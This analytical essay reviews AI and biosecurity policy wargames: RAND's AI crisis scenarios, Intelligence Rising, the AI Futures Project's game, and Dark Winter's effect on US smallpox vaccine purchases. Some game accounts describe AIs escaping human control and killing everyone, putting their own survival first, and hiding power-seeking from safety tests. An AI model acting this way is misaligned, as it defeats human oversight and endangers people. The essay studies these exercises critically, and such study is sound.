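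Early warning of outbreaks would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a virus, because it would also detect natural epidemics. People who disagree about the threat can still agree on this measure, as they can on hardening power stations in Robot Insurgency. That makes it a sensible recommendation, but players' support for it is only weak evidence that they took the AI part of the scenario seriously.

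Girven also announced a report on another scenario, Cyber Surprise, but his essay does not give its plot or the number of players. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research to consider what businesses and civil society could do about advanced AI. One of its suggestions is that companies using AI for important purposes should have procedures that let a person override it. This is relevant to Robot Insurgency, whose players found that the government could not switch off private machines by itself.

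### A government that had backed the wrong model

In 2026 RAND Europe ran exercises in this format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Its partners were the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Shamir and colleagues report that 15 to 20 senior officials took part in each session.

Basing the scenario on the International AI Safety Report (2026) was shrewd. Germany, the Netherlands and France, along with many other countries and international organisations, had nominated members of the report's advisory panel, so the officials had less reason to dismiss its assumptions as foreign or partisan. However, the report was not a wholly outside source, because its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is affiliated with Mila.

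FlowGPT, the model that criminals exploit in the first turn, comes from a national champion that the players' government has publicly supported and funded. To restrain the company, ministers would have to admit that they had failed to supervise it and accept the political and economic consequences of acting against a strategic asset. The American scenarios had nothing quite like this. Players in Robot Insurgency could look for an enemy, but here their own industrial policy was partly responsible for the trouble.

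The players also had to decide whether they were in a crisis. Robot Insurgency begins with 26 deaths, so nobody needs to debate whether it is serious. FlowGPT involves a growing number of attacks, each of which the police or a cybersecurity agency might handle as routine. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, and conclude that governments should agree beforehand on the thresholds at which AI incidents become a national crisis.

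At this stage the government still has leverage. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can block users, watch for misuse and add safeguards, and the government can press it to do so. The players also saw public funding and government purchases as ways to get more information from developers.

In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Criminals can now run copies on their own machines, where no company can cut them off, and threatening to withdraw FlowGPT's funding is no longer much use. This turn shows which measures depend on controlling the developer. For example, the players' proposals for protecting critical systems ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks to find weaknesses. Restricting FlowGPT would achieve little once criminals had an equivalent, but simulated attacks would still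 be useful.

The officials found that their agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first. They also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries. They needed international cooperation because the models crossed borders, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Some of the discussion was more hopeful, because players saw that a crisis would bring money and political attention they could use to build lasting institutions.

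Players also wanted governments to be able to test AI models themselves instead of relying on developers. Players in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency asked for something similar, and this agreement across countries and scenarios makes the finding more credible. But the UK AI Security Institute, one of the organisers, tests models as part of its work, and all three scenarios gave players a technical question they could not answer.

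### Who the players were

Officials were a minority of the Robot Insurgency players. The figures that Smith and colleagues give for each session add up as follows:

| Session | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 33 | 50 |

Of the 33 analysts, 15 were junior, nine of them in the third session. A junior analyst playing the secretary of defence is making an informed guess about what a secretary would say. The officials were more senior. Seven were current or former principals, and the former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations.

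RAND says it wanted a wide range of players because nobody knows which kind of experience will matter in an AI crisis. It also expected both technical experts and officials without technical training to make policy in a real crisis. These are good reasons to mix players when the aim is to collect ideas, but they are less persuasive for an exercise meant to show how officials would behave.

The mix of participants matters less than the totals suggest for findings that came up in all four sessions, because the fourth session consisted entirely of officials. These findings include the dispute over attribution, the wish for a targeted shutdown and the need to cooperate with China. Findings from only one or two sessions are harder to interpret, because the report doesn't identify the sessions.

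RAND's invitations may have introduced a different bias. The team started with officials whose current or last office had dealt with AI policy, then added agencies that AGI might affect. It also invited people recommended by those already on the list, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Officials who think the whole subject is hype were unlikely to be invited and perhaps less likely to accept. The sessions are therefore weak evidence of how such officials would react, although they are the people a warning most needs to reach.

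### How much four sessions can establish

It is safer to treat the four sessions, rather than the 50 players, as the independent observations, because people in a group respond to each other. One forceful player can put China on the agenda for everybody. But four is a small sample. If 70% of all possible groups would raise an issue, the chance that all four groups would raise it is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. An issue that came up in every session could therefore easily be one that 30% of groups would ignore. With ten sessions, as in Viral Uplift, the chance that every group would raise such an issue falls to about 3%. Both figures assume that RAND drew its groups at random, which it did not.

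Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view, and they plan to judge which policies are best only after running a scenario enough times to identify trends. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", but he also writes that the sessions show how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. The Robot Insurgency report does not measure the quality of decisions, which would be hard to do for a crisis that has never happened.

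According to a footnote, the team also made small changes to the story and the courses of action between sessions, using what it had learned to sharpen the discussion. Molander and colleagues had done the same in 1995. Fixing a confusing briefing probably produces a better discussion, but changes can also influence what later groups discuss. If the first group argues about China and the organisers then sharpen the part about China, later groups are more likely to argue about it too. Any issue that appeared in all four sessions must have appeared in the first, before any changes were made, but it is less certain how strongly later groups felt about it.

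### Coding and funding

The analysts who sorted the notes had watched the sessions, which would have helped them understand remarks that look obscure on paper, but they also knew what the scenario was meant to bring out. They had considerable freedom, since they could list a capability that no player had asked for if the discussion implied it. Because they were looking for missing capabilities and playbooks, almost any session would supply some, and it is hard to see how the method could lead to the conclusion that the government is adequately prepared.

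RAND's safeguards are a dedicated notetaker and peer review. Smith and colleagues thank two reviewers, whom they describe as colleagues. Reviewers can tell whether the conclusions follow from the summary, but not necessarily whether the summary fairly reports what players said. RAND could have two people who did not attend categorize the notes, and report how often they agreed. It could also publish the notes without names, which would let outsiders check the categories while still protecting serving officials.

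Philanthropic gifts paid for part of the work. The donors include Open Philanthropy, which had also funded Clade X and Event 201, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long supported research on the dangers of AI. RAND states that its researchers initiated the work independently and that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, and nothing in the report contradicts this. But donors can still affect which questions an institute has the money to study. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasized the risk of losing control of AI because people often describe it as very large even though it is unclear how it might arise.

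How much the donors' motives matter depends on the finding. The sessions provide no evidence that AI agents are likely to take over factories, because the organisers assumed it, and a reader who distrusts the donors loses nothing by ignoring that part. But the finding that nobody at the table knew which systems to unplug would be just as worrying if the attackers were human, so the donors' views on AI have little bearing on it.

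The finding about attribution is harder to assess, because the designers withheld the attacker's identity and found that players badly wanted to know it. Smith and colleagues propose testing it in future runs, where they may let players analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or give the country better-protected infrastructure, and see how much this helps. If players who know the attacker on the first day still cannot agree on a response, or have no means of carrying it out, faster attribution would be worth less than the first four groups believed.

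## Strategy games about the race to build advanced AI

In RAND's exercises, including the European ones that Shamir and colleagues describe, all the players act as members of a single cabinet, and the organisers write the crisis beforehand. In a strategy game, the danger comes from what rival teams do to each other. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, for example, learn from a briefing that China has decided to build AGI within a year. In a strategy game, another team would play China and might start such a programme only because the American team had cut off its chip supply.

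Strategy games could be more persuasive as warnings because the players help to cause the catastrophe, whereas players in a simulated cabinet can blame the scenario's author for it. But the players' choices in a strategy game still depend on rules that somebody wrote. Each game also develops differently, which is why Millot and colleagues rejected a two-sided game in the early 1990s.

### From free-form role-play to Intelligence Rising

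Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed Intelligence Rising, the best-documented game of this kind. It grew out of a role-play exercise they first tried in July 2017 and developed from 2018. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 early events with 3 to 70 participants each.

In the free-form version, players chose their own roles and could try anything. A game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In each turn, players negotiated and took private and public actions, and the facilitator then described how the world had changed, sometimes using random numbers to decide the outcome. The designers wanted actions to be realistic but not timid. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening.

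In one game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. When the game ended in 2035, unemployment was 17.1%, but a universal basic income kept the population fairly content. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars, and newspapers were reporting that somebody had built AGI.

Such games were hard to compare, and their outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's worldview. The designers therefore spent five days in Oxford in late summer 2019 writing a structured version. Its eight roles were a president and a defence chief each for the United States and China, and a chief executive and a head of AI research each for Alphabet and Tencent. An online version followed in 2020. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge centre where much of the work took place, lists five versions for different audiences and says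 the game should let decision-makers test their assumptions.

### What the teams do in a turn

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, explain the rules. There are usually four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. In each turn, a team makes two kinds of decision:

- It chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words. A government might regulate a company or spy on a rival, for example, and a company might lobby a government. The limit means that no team can deal with everything at once.
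- It divides its AI researchers, whom the game calls "talent", among research projects and products.

Teams commit to these decisions without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep their own choices secret afterwards. The facilitator then works out all the results together. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. These affect whether its policy actions succeed, and they change as a result of those actions.

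Technology advances along a "technology tree", a chart that shows which discoveries must come before others. The online version has two branches, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. At the fourth and highest level, teams can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the industrial revolution did. New products can cause "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but all the teams can lose together.

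In the 2019 rules, dice determine whether research succeeds, with one die for each unit of talent on a project. The facilitator decides most other things, including what happens when a government nationalises a company and how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be, which can determine whether humanity survives the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed somewhat on both nationalisation and safety.

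### An example turn

Suppose it is 2026 in the game. The American government uses a policy action to block all exports of AI chips to China. The Chinese government does not yet know this, and secretly uses its cyber power to spy on the American company's laboratory.

Suppose, for illustration, that the American and Chinese companies each have six units of talent and want to reach the next level of the technology tree. A project rolls one die for each unit assigned to it and succeeds if at least one die shows a six. A company that puts all six units into the project has a 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%, chance of success. If it moves two units to safety research, its chance of reaching the next level falls to 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%, but it gains a 31% chance of making progress on safety.

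What the company fears most is that its rival will advance while it doesn't. That chance depends on what both companies do:

| This company's dice for the next level | Rival's dice for the next level | Chance that only the rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 22% |
| 4 | 6 | 32% |
| 4 | 4 | 25% |
| 6 | 4 | 17% |

Each company is less likely to fall behind if it puts nothing into safety, whatever its rival does. If both agreed to move two units to safety, each company's risk of falling behind would rise only from 22% to 25%. But either could cut its own risk to 17% by breaking the agreement, and secret research makes cheating hard to detect.

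In one possible turn, both companies put everything into the race and only the American one succeeds. The facilitator then decides that Chinese spies have stolen its results and tells the Chinese team in private, while everyone hears about the export ban. China starts the next turn with fewer chips, the stolen results and a new grievance.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which an American team imposed the same export ban. The moderator told the players that the ban had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. This judgement is reasonable, but another moderator might have said that the ban would slow China down and make war less likely.

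### How the Paris game ended

The 12 players in Paris were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. In their game, a series of breakthroughs put human-level AI within reach by 2027, but no team had spent anything on safety research that turn. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, warned that a catastrophe was now only a matter of time and that the teams would stand a better chance if they worked together, but they kept racing.

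In 2027 one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found security flaws that let it escape human control, and eventually killed everyone with a new form of nanotechnology.

The players chose to race, neglected safety and released the model. The rules and the moderator, not the players, determined what an unsafe model would do. A sceptic could accept that real governments and companies would behave like the players and still think the model would only have embarrassed its maker.

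### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Their evidence comes from the three people who ran the games, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Gruetzemacher himself, who had all helped design them.

Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often already worried about AI. Existing groups arranged the other 38 for their own members:

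| Kind of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and non-governmental organisations | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Other training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

The list has no category for governments, though some officials may have played in the other groups. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, which probably made their teams' moves more realistic. But most of these players were not the sceptical officials a warning needs to reach, and the organisers mostly found groups by word of mouth among people interested in AI risk.

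Racing was common. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes the designers, who write that companies emphasised safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying the most advanced AI.

Teams also cooperated, but often not firmly enough. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list both international agreements and threats to those agreements as recurring themes. In the earlier games, Avin and colleagues noticed that players reached agreements more easily if they started early, or if a major accident or an unsafe technology put them all in danger. Avin and colleagues thought cooperation on safety was often necessary for everybody to do well.

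Players tended to pay attention to safety late. In most games, companies developed AI faster than governments could plan for it, and governments usually adopted policies in reaction to problems that had already appeared. In almost all the games that Avin and colleagues describe, players kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved destabilising.

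These patterns rest largely on the memories of the facilitators, who filled in record forms after only 17 of the 43 games and wrote reports for clients after about a quarter. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, asked each facilitator to write down answers separately before the group discussed them. But the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

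### What the designers want decision-makers to hear

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also set out what they think policymakers should know. Governments need to take the dangers of AI seriously, from disinformation to human extinction, and to understand that nobody yet knows how to give AI systems appropriate values. AI can destabilise society long before it reaches its most advanced form, so governments should act before the first serious accidents. A few companies, and the countries that govern them, have most of the control over how AI develops, partly because the leading models need so much computing power. Governments will keep dealing with the effects of the last generation of AI unless they slow progress or invest in looking ahead.

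Not all of this comes from the games. Saeri first asked the facilitators which things "need to be communicated to decision-makers", which invites advice as well as observations. The point about concentrated power, for instance, relies on facts about the market for AI chips and where leading researchers work. Readers can check those facts independently of the games, and they are better evidence for the claim than games with two companies, however many are played.

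### The AI Futures Project's exercise

Another well-known game comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI systems become better than people at AI research and use this ability to build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The game lets players see whether other choices would lead to a different outcome.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in a game he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, including one as the US president, one as the president's chief of staff, and one who represented everybody who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and a facilitator from the project ran the session. The players made their own decisions, but AI improved at the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario.

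Adler, playing the AI, rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival before the good of humanity. He then had to pursue these values as the AI became more capable, and he says a real superintelligence would have better plans than his. The game may therefore understate what such an AI could do, unless the facilitator compensates by being generous to the AI player.

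A participant has described two of the project's sessions. In one, the US government was competent, very worried about AI and willing to lead an international agreement to pause its development, and the humans won easily. In the other, "Optimal China", China had this attitude instead, and the AIs won easily. The United States had more computing power and more influence over other countries, so China could offer little to an American side that didn't share its fears. American companies didn't notice that their AI was seeking power, because they tested it for flagrant misbehaviour, which it avoided. China also had little time, because the session began only about nine months before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

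The first session resembled "AI 2040: Plan A", a policy the project itself recommends, written by its executive director Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors. Lawfare describes the plan as a way to delay superintelligence. It worked in the game, but the organisers had given the US government the will and competence to carry it out, which many people would consider the hard part. Comparing the two sessions is more informative, because it suggests that a pause depends on which country wants it. Still, this is only one game of each kind, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively.

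It is unclear how many officials have played. Adler writes that his fellow players drew on experience in AI and national security, but does not name them. Confidentiality rules at some sessions prevent participants from saying who attended. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the project's appeal for a developer, reports positive reviews from players but mentions none from government. The AI 2027 team hopes millions of people will eventually play an online version, with AI models taking the other roles.

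### Strategy games inside government

The clearest known case of a government simulating the AI race began in 2022. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he started a planning process for AGI that year. Officials from the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, among others, met in the White House Situation Room to try to anticipate what the United States and China would do, partly by "playing them against each other". The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

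More recent games for American officials have covered related subjects. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, reports that members of Congress took part in an exercise at CSIS in July 2026 where they had to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. AI was a weapon in this exercise, whereas the teams in Intelligence Rising compete to build advanced AI.

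The CIA has experimented with AI models as players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which people play with or against characters controlled by language models. The agency ran the project with the technology investor In-Q-Tel to study how people and AI can work together. Similar software might make it cheaper to run a game about the AI race repeatedly, although the models would introduce their own assumptions.

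In 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios he hoped to run Intelligence Rising for members of the Trump administration, because it would help them realise that countries have to coordinate on AI development. He also said the race in the game is very sensitive to who holds power in the United States.

### Whether the games return their designers' beliefs

An official who accepted Gruetzemacher's invitation might reasonably object that Gruetzemacher already knew what the game would teach. TIME makes a similar criticism, noting that the researchers behind Intelligence Rising expect extremely powerful AI within a few years and think it very likely to be dangerous. Both assumptions are built into the rules, and if those assumptions are wrong, the game's outcomes have little to do with reality.

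The designers' own account supports part of this criticism. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. They report that companies outpaced governments in most games, but this result partly reflects the rules.

The AI Futures Project's game and scenario have also shaped each other. *AI 2027* lists wargames among its influences, along with trends, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, and the scenario now sets the pace of the exercise. If early players acted on a mistaken idea about AI, the mistake could have entered the scenario and been presented to later players as fact.

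Facilitators can introduce their own beliefs during play, and even sympathetic players notice. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes The Endgame, another game about the AI race, in which about 40 people play AI companies, investors and the Chinese government for three rounds. A commenter who had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures Project's game wanted the results to depend less on the game master's quick decisions. The commenter also felt they had learned about as much in an hour and a half of The Endgame as in more than six hours of the other game, so a more elaborate game isn't necessarily more instructive.

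Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who designed Intelligence Rising, warn that its facilitators may have pushed the story in particular directions. They also note that the facilitators designed the game, ran it, wrote the paper and recruited new facilitators through their own networks. The designers' main defence is that the game is meant to explore plausible futures and raise awareness of risks, not to predict what will happen. Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how quickly things can go wrong. This defence answers people who want a forecast, but it is less reassuring to an official who wonders whether the concern the game raises is justified.

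Avin and colleagues offer more practical answers. After each game, the facilitator reveals anything hidden, and players can dispute the facilitator's rulings on their actions. The facilitator also tells them that the timeline is deliberately fast, partly to make the game more dramatic and partly because leaders will need preparation if AI does transform society within decades. This helps, but players hear it only after several hours of playing on that timeline.

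They also cite research in which groups that acted out the opposing sides of real conflicts predicted the resulting decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. This is a good reason to take the players' negotiations seriously, but it doesn't support the assumptions about technology, because role-playing a chief executive does not reveal whether an AI system will try to escape.

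### Which patterns depend on the players

The objection therefore applies to some of the games' lessons much more than to others.

| Pattern | What the rules or facilitator decide | What the players decide |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives within a few years | The levels of technology and how fast teams can climb them | Whether to slow down |
| Companies outpace governments | Companies cause problems unless governments act early | Whether governments act early |
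| Teams race and neglect safety | Safety work uses scarce researchers, and a rival may win first | How to divide the researchers |
| Agreements are fragile | Teams can hide their research | Whether to make agreements and keep them |
| Unsafe AI causes a catastrophe | How safe the AI is and what it does | Whether to release it |

In these games, the rules mostly determine how fast AI progresses and how much harm unsafe AI causes, so playing them repeatedly cannot provide evidence about either.

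The rules make racing attractive, as the example turn shows, but they do not force anyone to spend nothing on safety. In Paris the moderator practically told the players to cooperate, but they still raced. This is some evidence that the pressure to compete is strong even for people who have just heard a warning.

There are other explanations. Avin and colleagues told players to pursue the goals of their roles, so someone who thinks technology executives are reckless may play one recklessly. If most players share that opinion, the results will keep appearing to confirm it. Players also know that the game will end by evening and that nobody will really die, so they can gamble on an unsafe model more easily than a real company could.

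Organisers could learn more by changing one rule at a time, such as making safety research free or letting every team see the others' work, and counting how often players still race. A facilitator who doubts that AI is dangerous could run some of the games. The AI Futures Project's game already leaves the AI's values partly to chance, so players cannot be sure that the system they build will turn against them. Sceptical officials could set the odds before play begins, and would then find it harder to dismiss a bad ending as the designers' opinion.

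## What Dark Winter changed in US policy

An exercise can alarm its players without changing government policy. Dark Winter is a good case for checking this because hearings, contracts and participants' recollections document what followed. The boldest claim comes from Pitt Med's 2004 profile of O'Toole and her colleagues. According to the profile, they briefed Vice President Dick Cheney in September 2001, and the government ordered new smallpox vaccine within the week. Events did unfold roughly this way, but the government already had a contract for new vaccine, and the September 11 attacks had just happened.

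### The summer before the attacks

The organisers had invited observers from federal agencies and, by Hamre's count, from six congressional committees. On 23 July 2001, a month after the exercise, Hamre, Nunn, Keating and others presented it to a House subcommittee with video clips. Shays, the chairman, said that watching had made him very uneasy. He said he would rather prepare for an attack like the one in the exercise than for a stray North Korean missile if he had money for only one.

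Shays did not need much persuading, however, and told the witnesses that this was the subcommittee's 20th hearing or briefing on the issue. The executive branch was already interested too. Jerome Hauer, who had run emergency management in New York City and took part in the exercise, testified that the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, had made bioterrorism a high priority. Cheney's office was coordinating a review across government agencies, and Hamre had an appointment with Cheney's chief of staff the next day. The record of the House Committee on Government Reform suggests that Cheney's staff knew about Dark Winter seven weeks before 11 September.

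Nunn made twelve recommendations, which appear in NTI's *U.S. Not Prepared for Biological Weapons Attack*. He wanted the government to fill its drug and vaccine stockpile and spread it over several secure sites. He asked for plans to treat a surge of hospital patients, better disease surveillance, modern quarantine laws and peaceful research jobs for former Soviet weapons scientists. He also recommended that the most senior officials take part in exercises like Dark Winter, and Hamre told the subcommittee that this recommendation mattered most.

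Hamburg explained at the hearing that officials had decided some years earlier that the country needed more smallpox vaccine, and that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) already had a contract for 40 million doses, which she expected in 2005. The players had also learned of this contract during the exercise, from a script by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense that put the first deliveries in 2004.

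Senators Mary Landrieu and Pat Roberts, the leaders of an Armed Services subcommittee, decided before 11 September to hold a hearing on Dark Winter. The attacks can't explain that decision, so it is good evidence of early influence, though only in catching the attention of two senators who were already worried. At a meeting about a week before the attacks, both had named bioterrorism as the greatest threat to the United States, according to the Senate Committee on Armed Services' *The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism* (2002).

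### Cheney's briefing and the anthrax letters

After 11 September, the organisers no longer had to seek out officials to brief. Cheney watched the videotapes soon after the attacks and then asked for a briefing. According to Lakoff, the organisers also briefed congressional leaders and Tom Ridge, later the first secretary of homeland security.

Larsen brought a vial of harmless white powder, as fine as weapons-grade anthrax, to these meetings as a prop. He told a reporter that Cheney had asked him what a biological weapon looked like, and that no security officer had ever questioned him about the vial, even at the White House. The story appears in Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism*.

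Thompson had another source of advice. Five days after the attacks, he asked Donald Henderson to help with a strategy against biological weapons, including a smallpox vaccination programme, as Government Executive (2003) reports. Henderson had founded the Hopkins centre, but he had also led the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, so Thompson had reason to call him even without the exercise. In early October, Thompson asked Congress for about $800 million to prepare for bioterrorism, according to California Healthline's *Thompson Admits U.S. Unprepared for Bioterror Attack*. On 1 November, he put Henderson in charge of a new preparedness office at HHS, as PBS's *Battling Bioterrorism* reports.

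By the time Landrieu's subcommittee met on 25 October, someone had mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and two postal workers were among the dead. The subcommittee's members watched the Dark Winter presentation before the public session began. Senator Susan Collins called the scenario "eerily prescient", although anthrax does not spread from person to person and the real attack was far smaller.

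Senator Carl Levin said he had already talked to President Bush about vaccinating everybody against smallpox. Levin supposed that the vaccine might kill one person in 1,000, and calculated that this would mean 10,000 deaths among 100 million people. That rate would actually mean 100,000 deaths, but it was much too high. In Dark Winter, 12 million doses killed 200 people, or one in 60,000, which would mean about 1,700 deaths among 100 million. Levin had seen the film and remembered Nunn's dilemma over the scarce vaccine, but he evidently did not remember how dangerous the vaccine was.

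O'Toole advised the senators against vaccinating people unless there was a clear threat. She thought a stockpile was very important, but that the country had more urgent things to spend money on than vaccinating everyone. Nunn and Larsen also preferred to keep the vaccine ready in storage.

When Roberts asked how the executive branch had reacted to the briefings, Nunn said officials were alarmed at first and then realised they had to act. He thought Thompson's recent decisions on vaccine were "probably an outgrowth of this kind of discussion". This is the most direct testimony that the exercise affected the purchases. But Nunn had played the president and was promoting the exercise's lessons, and "this kind of discussion" could refer to more than Dark Winter.

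### Where 286 million doses came from

In a press release of 28 November, HHS (2001) announced that the country would have 286 million doses by the end of 2002, enough for every citizen. Most of the new vaccine would come from the British company Acambis. The total had four parts:

| Part of the stockpile | Doses | When officials acted | Possible influence of Dark Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Acambis contract | 40 million | September 2000 | None, as it came nine months before the exercise |
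| Addition to that contract, with faster delivery of the whole order | 14 million | September 2001 | Possible |
| Old vaccine, diluted to make five times as many doses | 77 million | Research under way by November 2001 | Unclear |
| Second Acambis contract | 155 million | November 2001 | Possible, but after the anthrax letters |

The second row fits Pitt Med's claim best. HHS dates the change to September, although BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, puts it in October. The article about Larsen's vial says that the delivery date changed "in the past week" and that Cheney put his question to Larsen "the other day", so the two events were close together. But the government enlarged an existing order by about a third and brought delivery forward from 2004 to late 2002, rather than placing a new order.

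The much larger contract came about two months later. Thompson had first planned to buy 300 million doses, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Awards $428M Smallpox Vaccine Contract To Acambis-Baxter Joint Venture*. He bought about half as many, at $2.76 each, and relied on the other contract and the diluted old vaccine for the rest.

HHS found that the old vaccine had kept its potency, which contradicts Pitt Med's report that most of it was useless because of its age and poor storage. Early results also suggested that the diluted vaccine worked as well as the full-strength vaccine. Diluting the 12 million doses in Dark Winter in the same way would have given the players 60 million, and far less reason to argue over them.

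### What would have happened without the exercise

The eleven weeks between Dark Winter and 11 September are the closest thing to a test of what the exercise could do by itself. In that time its organisers got one hearing, the promise of another and an appointment in Cheney's office. But HHS's account of the vaccine contracts lists no change between September 2000 and September 2001. After the attacks, officials changed the contract within weeks. The exercise alone was probably not enough to change it, though eleven weeks is a short time to change government spending.

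It is harder to tell whether the attacks would have been enough without the exercise. Officials had decided to buy 40 million doses before Dark Winter, so they already knew the old stock was too small. Lakoff describes a 1999 meeting at which the government's biodefence experts all agreed that smallpox was the main biological threat to prepare for. Several national commissions had warned about terrorism, and in May 2000 the government had run its own large exercise, Top-Off, which included a simulated biological attack on Denver. Even without Dark Winter, Thompson would have had Henderson's advice and Cheney would have had many other warnings.

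Other governments provide a rough comparison. BioWorld reports that Acambis signed contracts in 2003 to supply ten of them with emergency smallpox vaccine for a total of $30 million. Probably few of their leaders were briefed on Dark Winter. This suggests that fear of terrorism could lead governments to buy vaccine even without a briefing, though some may have just followed the American example.

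Official histories also mostly credit the attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Smallpox Vaccine Stockpile and Vaccination Policy* attributes the growing interest in smallpox to the terrorism of autumn 2001. A report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, begins its account of smallpox preparations with 11 September. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defence, cites Dark Winter in an endnote to his memoir (The Rumsfeld Papers, *Chapter 26*), beside a newspaper article on the danger of germ attacks. The endnote shows that Rumsfeld or his researchers knew of the exercise, but not that it changed a decision.

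Cheney also had a personal reason to fear biological weapons. ABC News' *Cheney Thought He Had Lethal Anthrax Dose* (2008) reports Jane Mayer's account of a White House scare on 18 October 2001, which left Cheney convinced he had been exposed to anthrax. The scare cannot explain the decision to buy vaccine for everybody because, according to *Stockpiling Vaccine*, the *New York Times* reported that plan the same day. It may have influenced what he later wanted done with the vaccine.

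Dark Winter may better explain why officials chose smallpox. The terrorists of 2001 had used aeroplanes and anthrax, but the government's most ambitious vaccine purchase was for smallpox. Cheney and other officials had just watched a film in which smallpox overwhelmed the country because there was too little vaccine, and buying more was an obvious remedy. They also had other reasons to choose smallpox. It is contagious and had no treatment, while antibiotics could cure anthrax if patients took them early enough, and experts had favoured making smallpox the priority since at least 1999.

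Dark Winter probably made it easier for senior officials to agree on smallpox, and may have sped up the first contract change by days or weeks. Without it, the United States would probably still have bought a large stock of vaccine, perhaps a little later. Its influence on later exercises is easier to believe, because a terrorist attack is not by itself a reason to hold role-playing exercises. Hamre mainly asked for more of them, and Lakoff notes that RAND soon ran a nationwide series for public health officials under a CDC contract. But Top-Off had already set an example for such exercises.

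### The vaccination campaign of 2002 and 2003

When HHS announced the stockpile, it did not intend to use the vaccine before an outbreak. The department thought an outbreak was much less likely than serious complications from the vaccine. If smallpox appeared, the CDC planned to use ring vaccination.

The vaccination plans grew over the next year. Officials at first expected to vaccinate 10,000 to 20,000 emergency workers in advance. The Los Angeles Times' *More in Hospitals Will Be in Need of Smallpox Vaccine* (2002) reports that in July 2002 Henderson called this far too few and said that hundreds of thousands of emergency room staff would probably need the vaccine. By November, according to Government Executive's *HHS official says threat of smallpox attack low* (2002), some members of the administration wanted to vaccinate the whole population while others still favoured a limited programme,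 and Bush had to settle the disagreement.

Bush announced the decision on 13 December 2002. The National Academies quote him as saying that the government had "no information that a smallpox release is imminent" but that it was prudent to prepare. Ridge said the vaccine would go to soldiers, emergency workers and embassy staff in dangerous regions, according to the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *Officials Detail Smallpox Vaccination Plans*. The government hoped to vaccinate half a million health care workers, according to *Wisdom Teachers* (2009), an article for hospital infection specialists, but only about 40,000 (8%) took part.

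The offer was not very attractive. The vaccine contains a live virus that can harm the recipient and spread to patients. The Congressional Research Service expected people injured by the vaccine to rely on ordinary health insurance and workers' compensation for their medical costs. A nurse had to accept a small immediate risk to prepare for an attack that the president did not describe as imminent.

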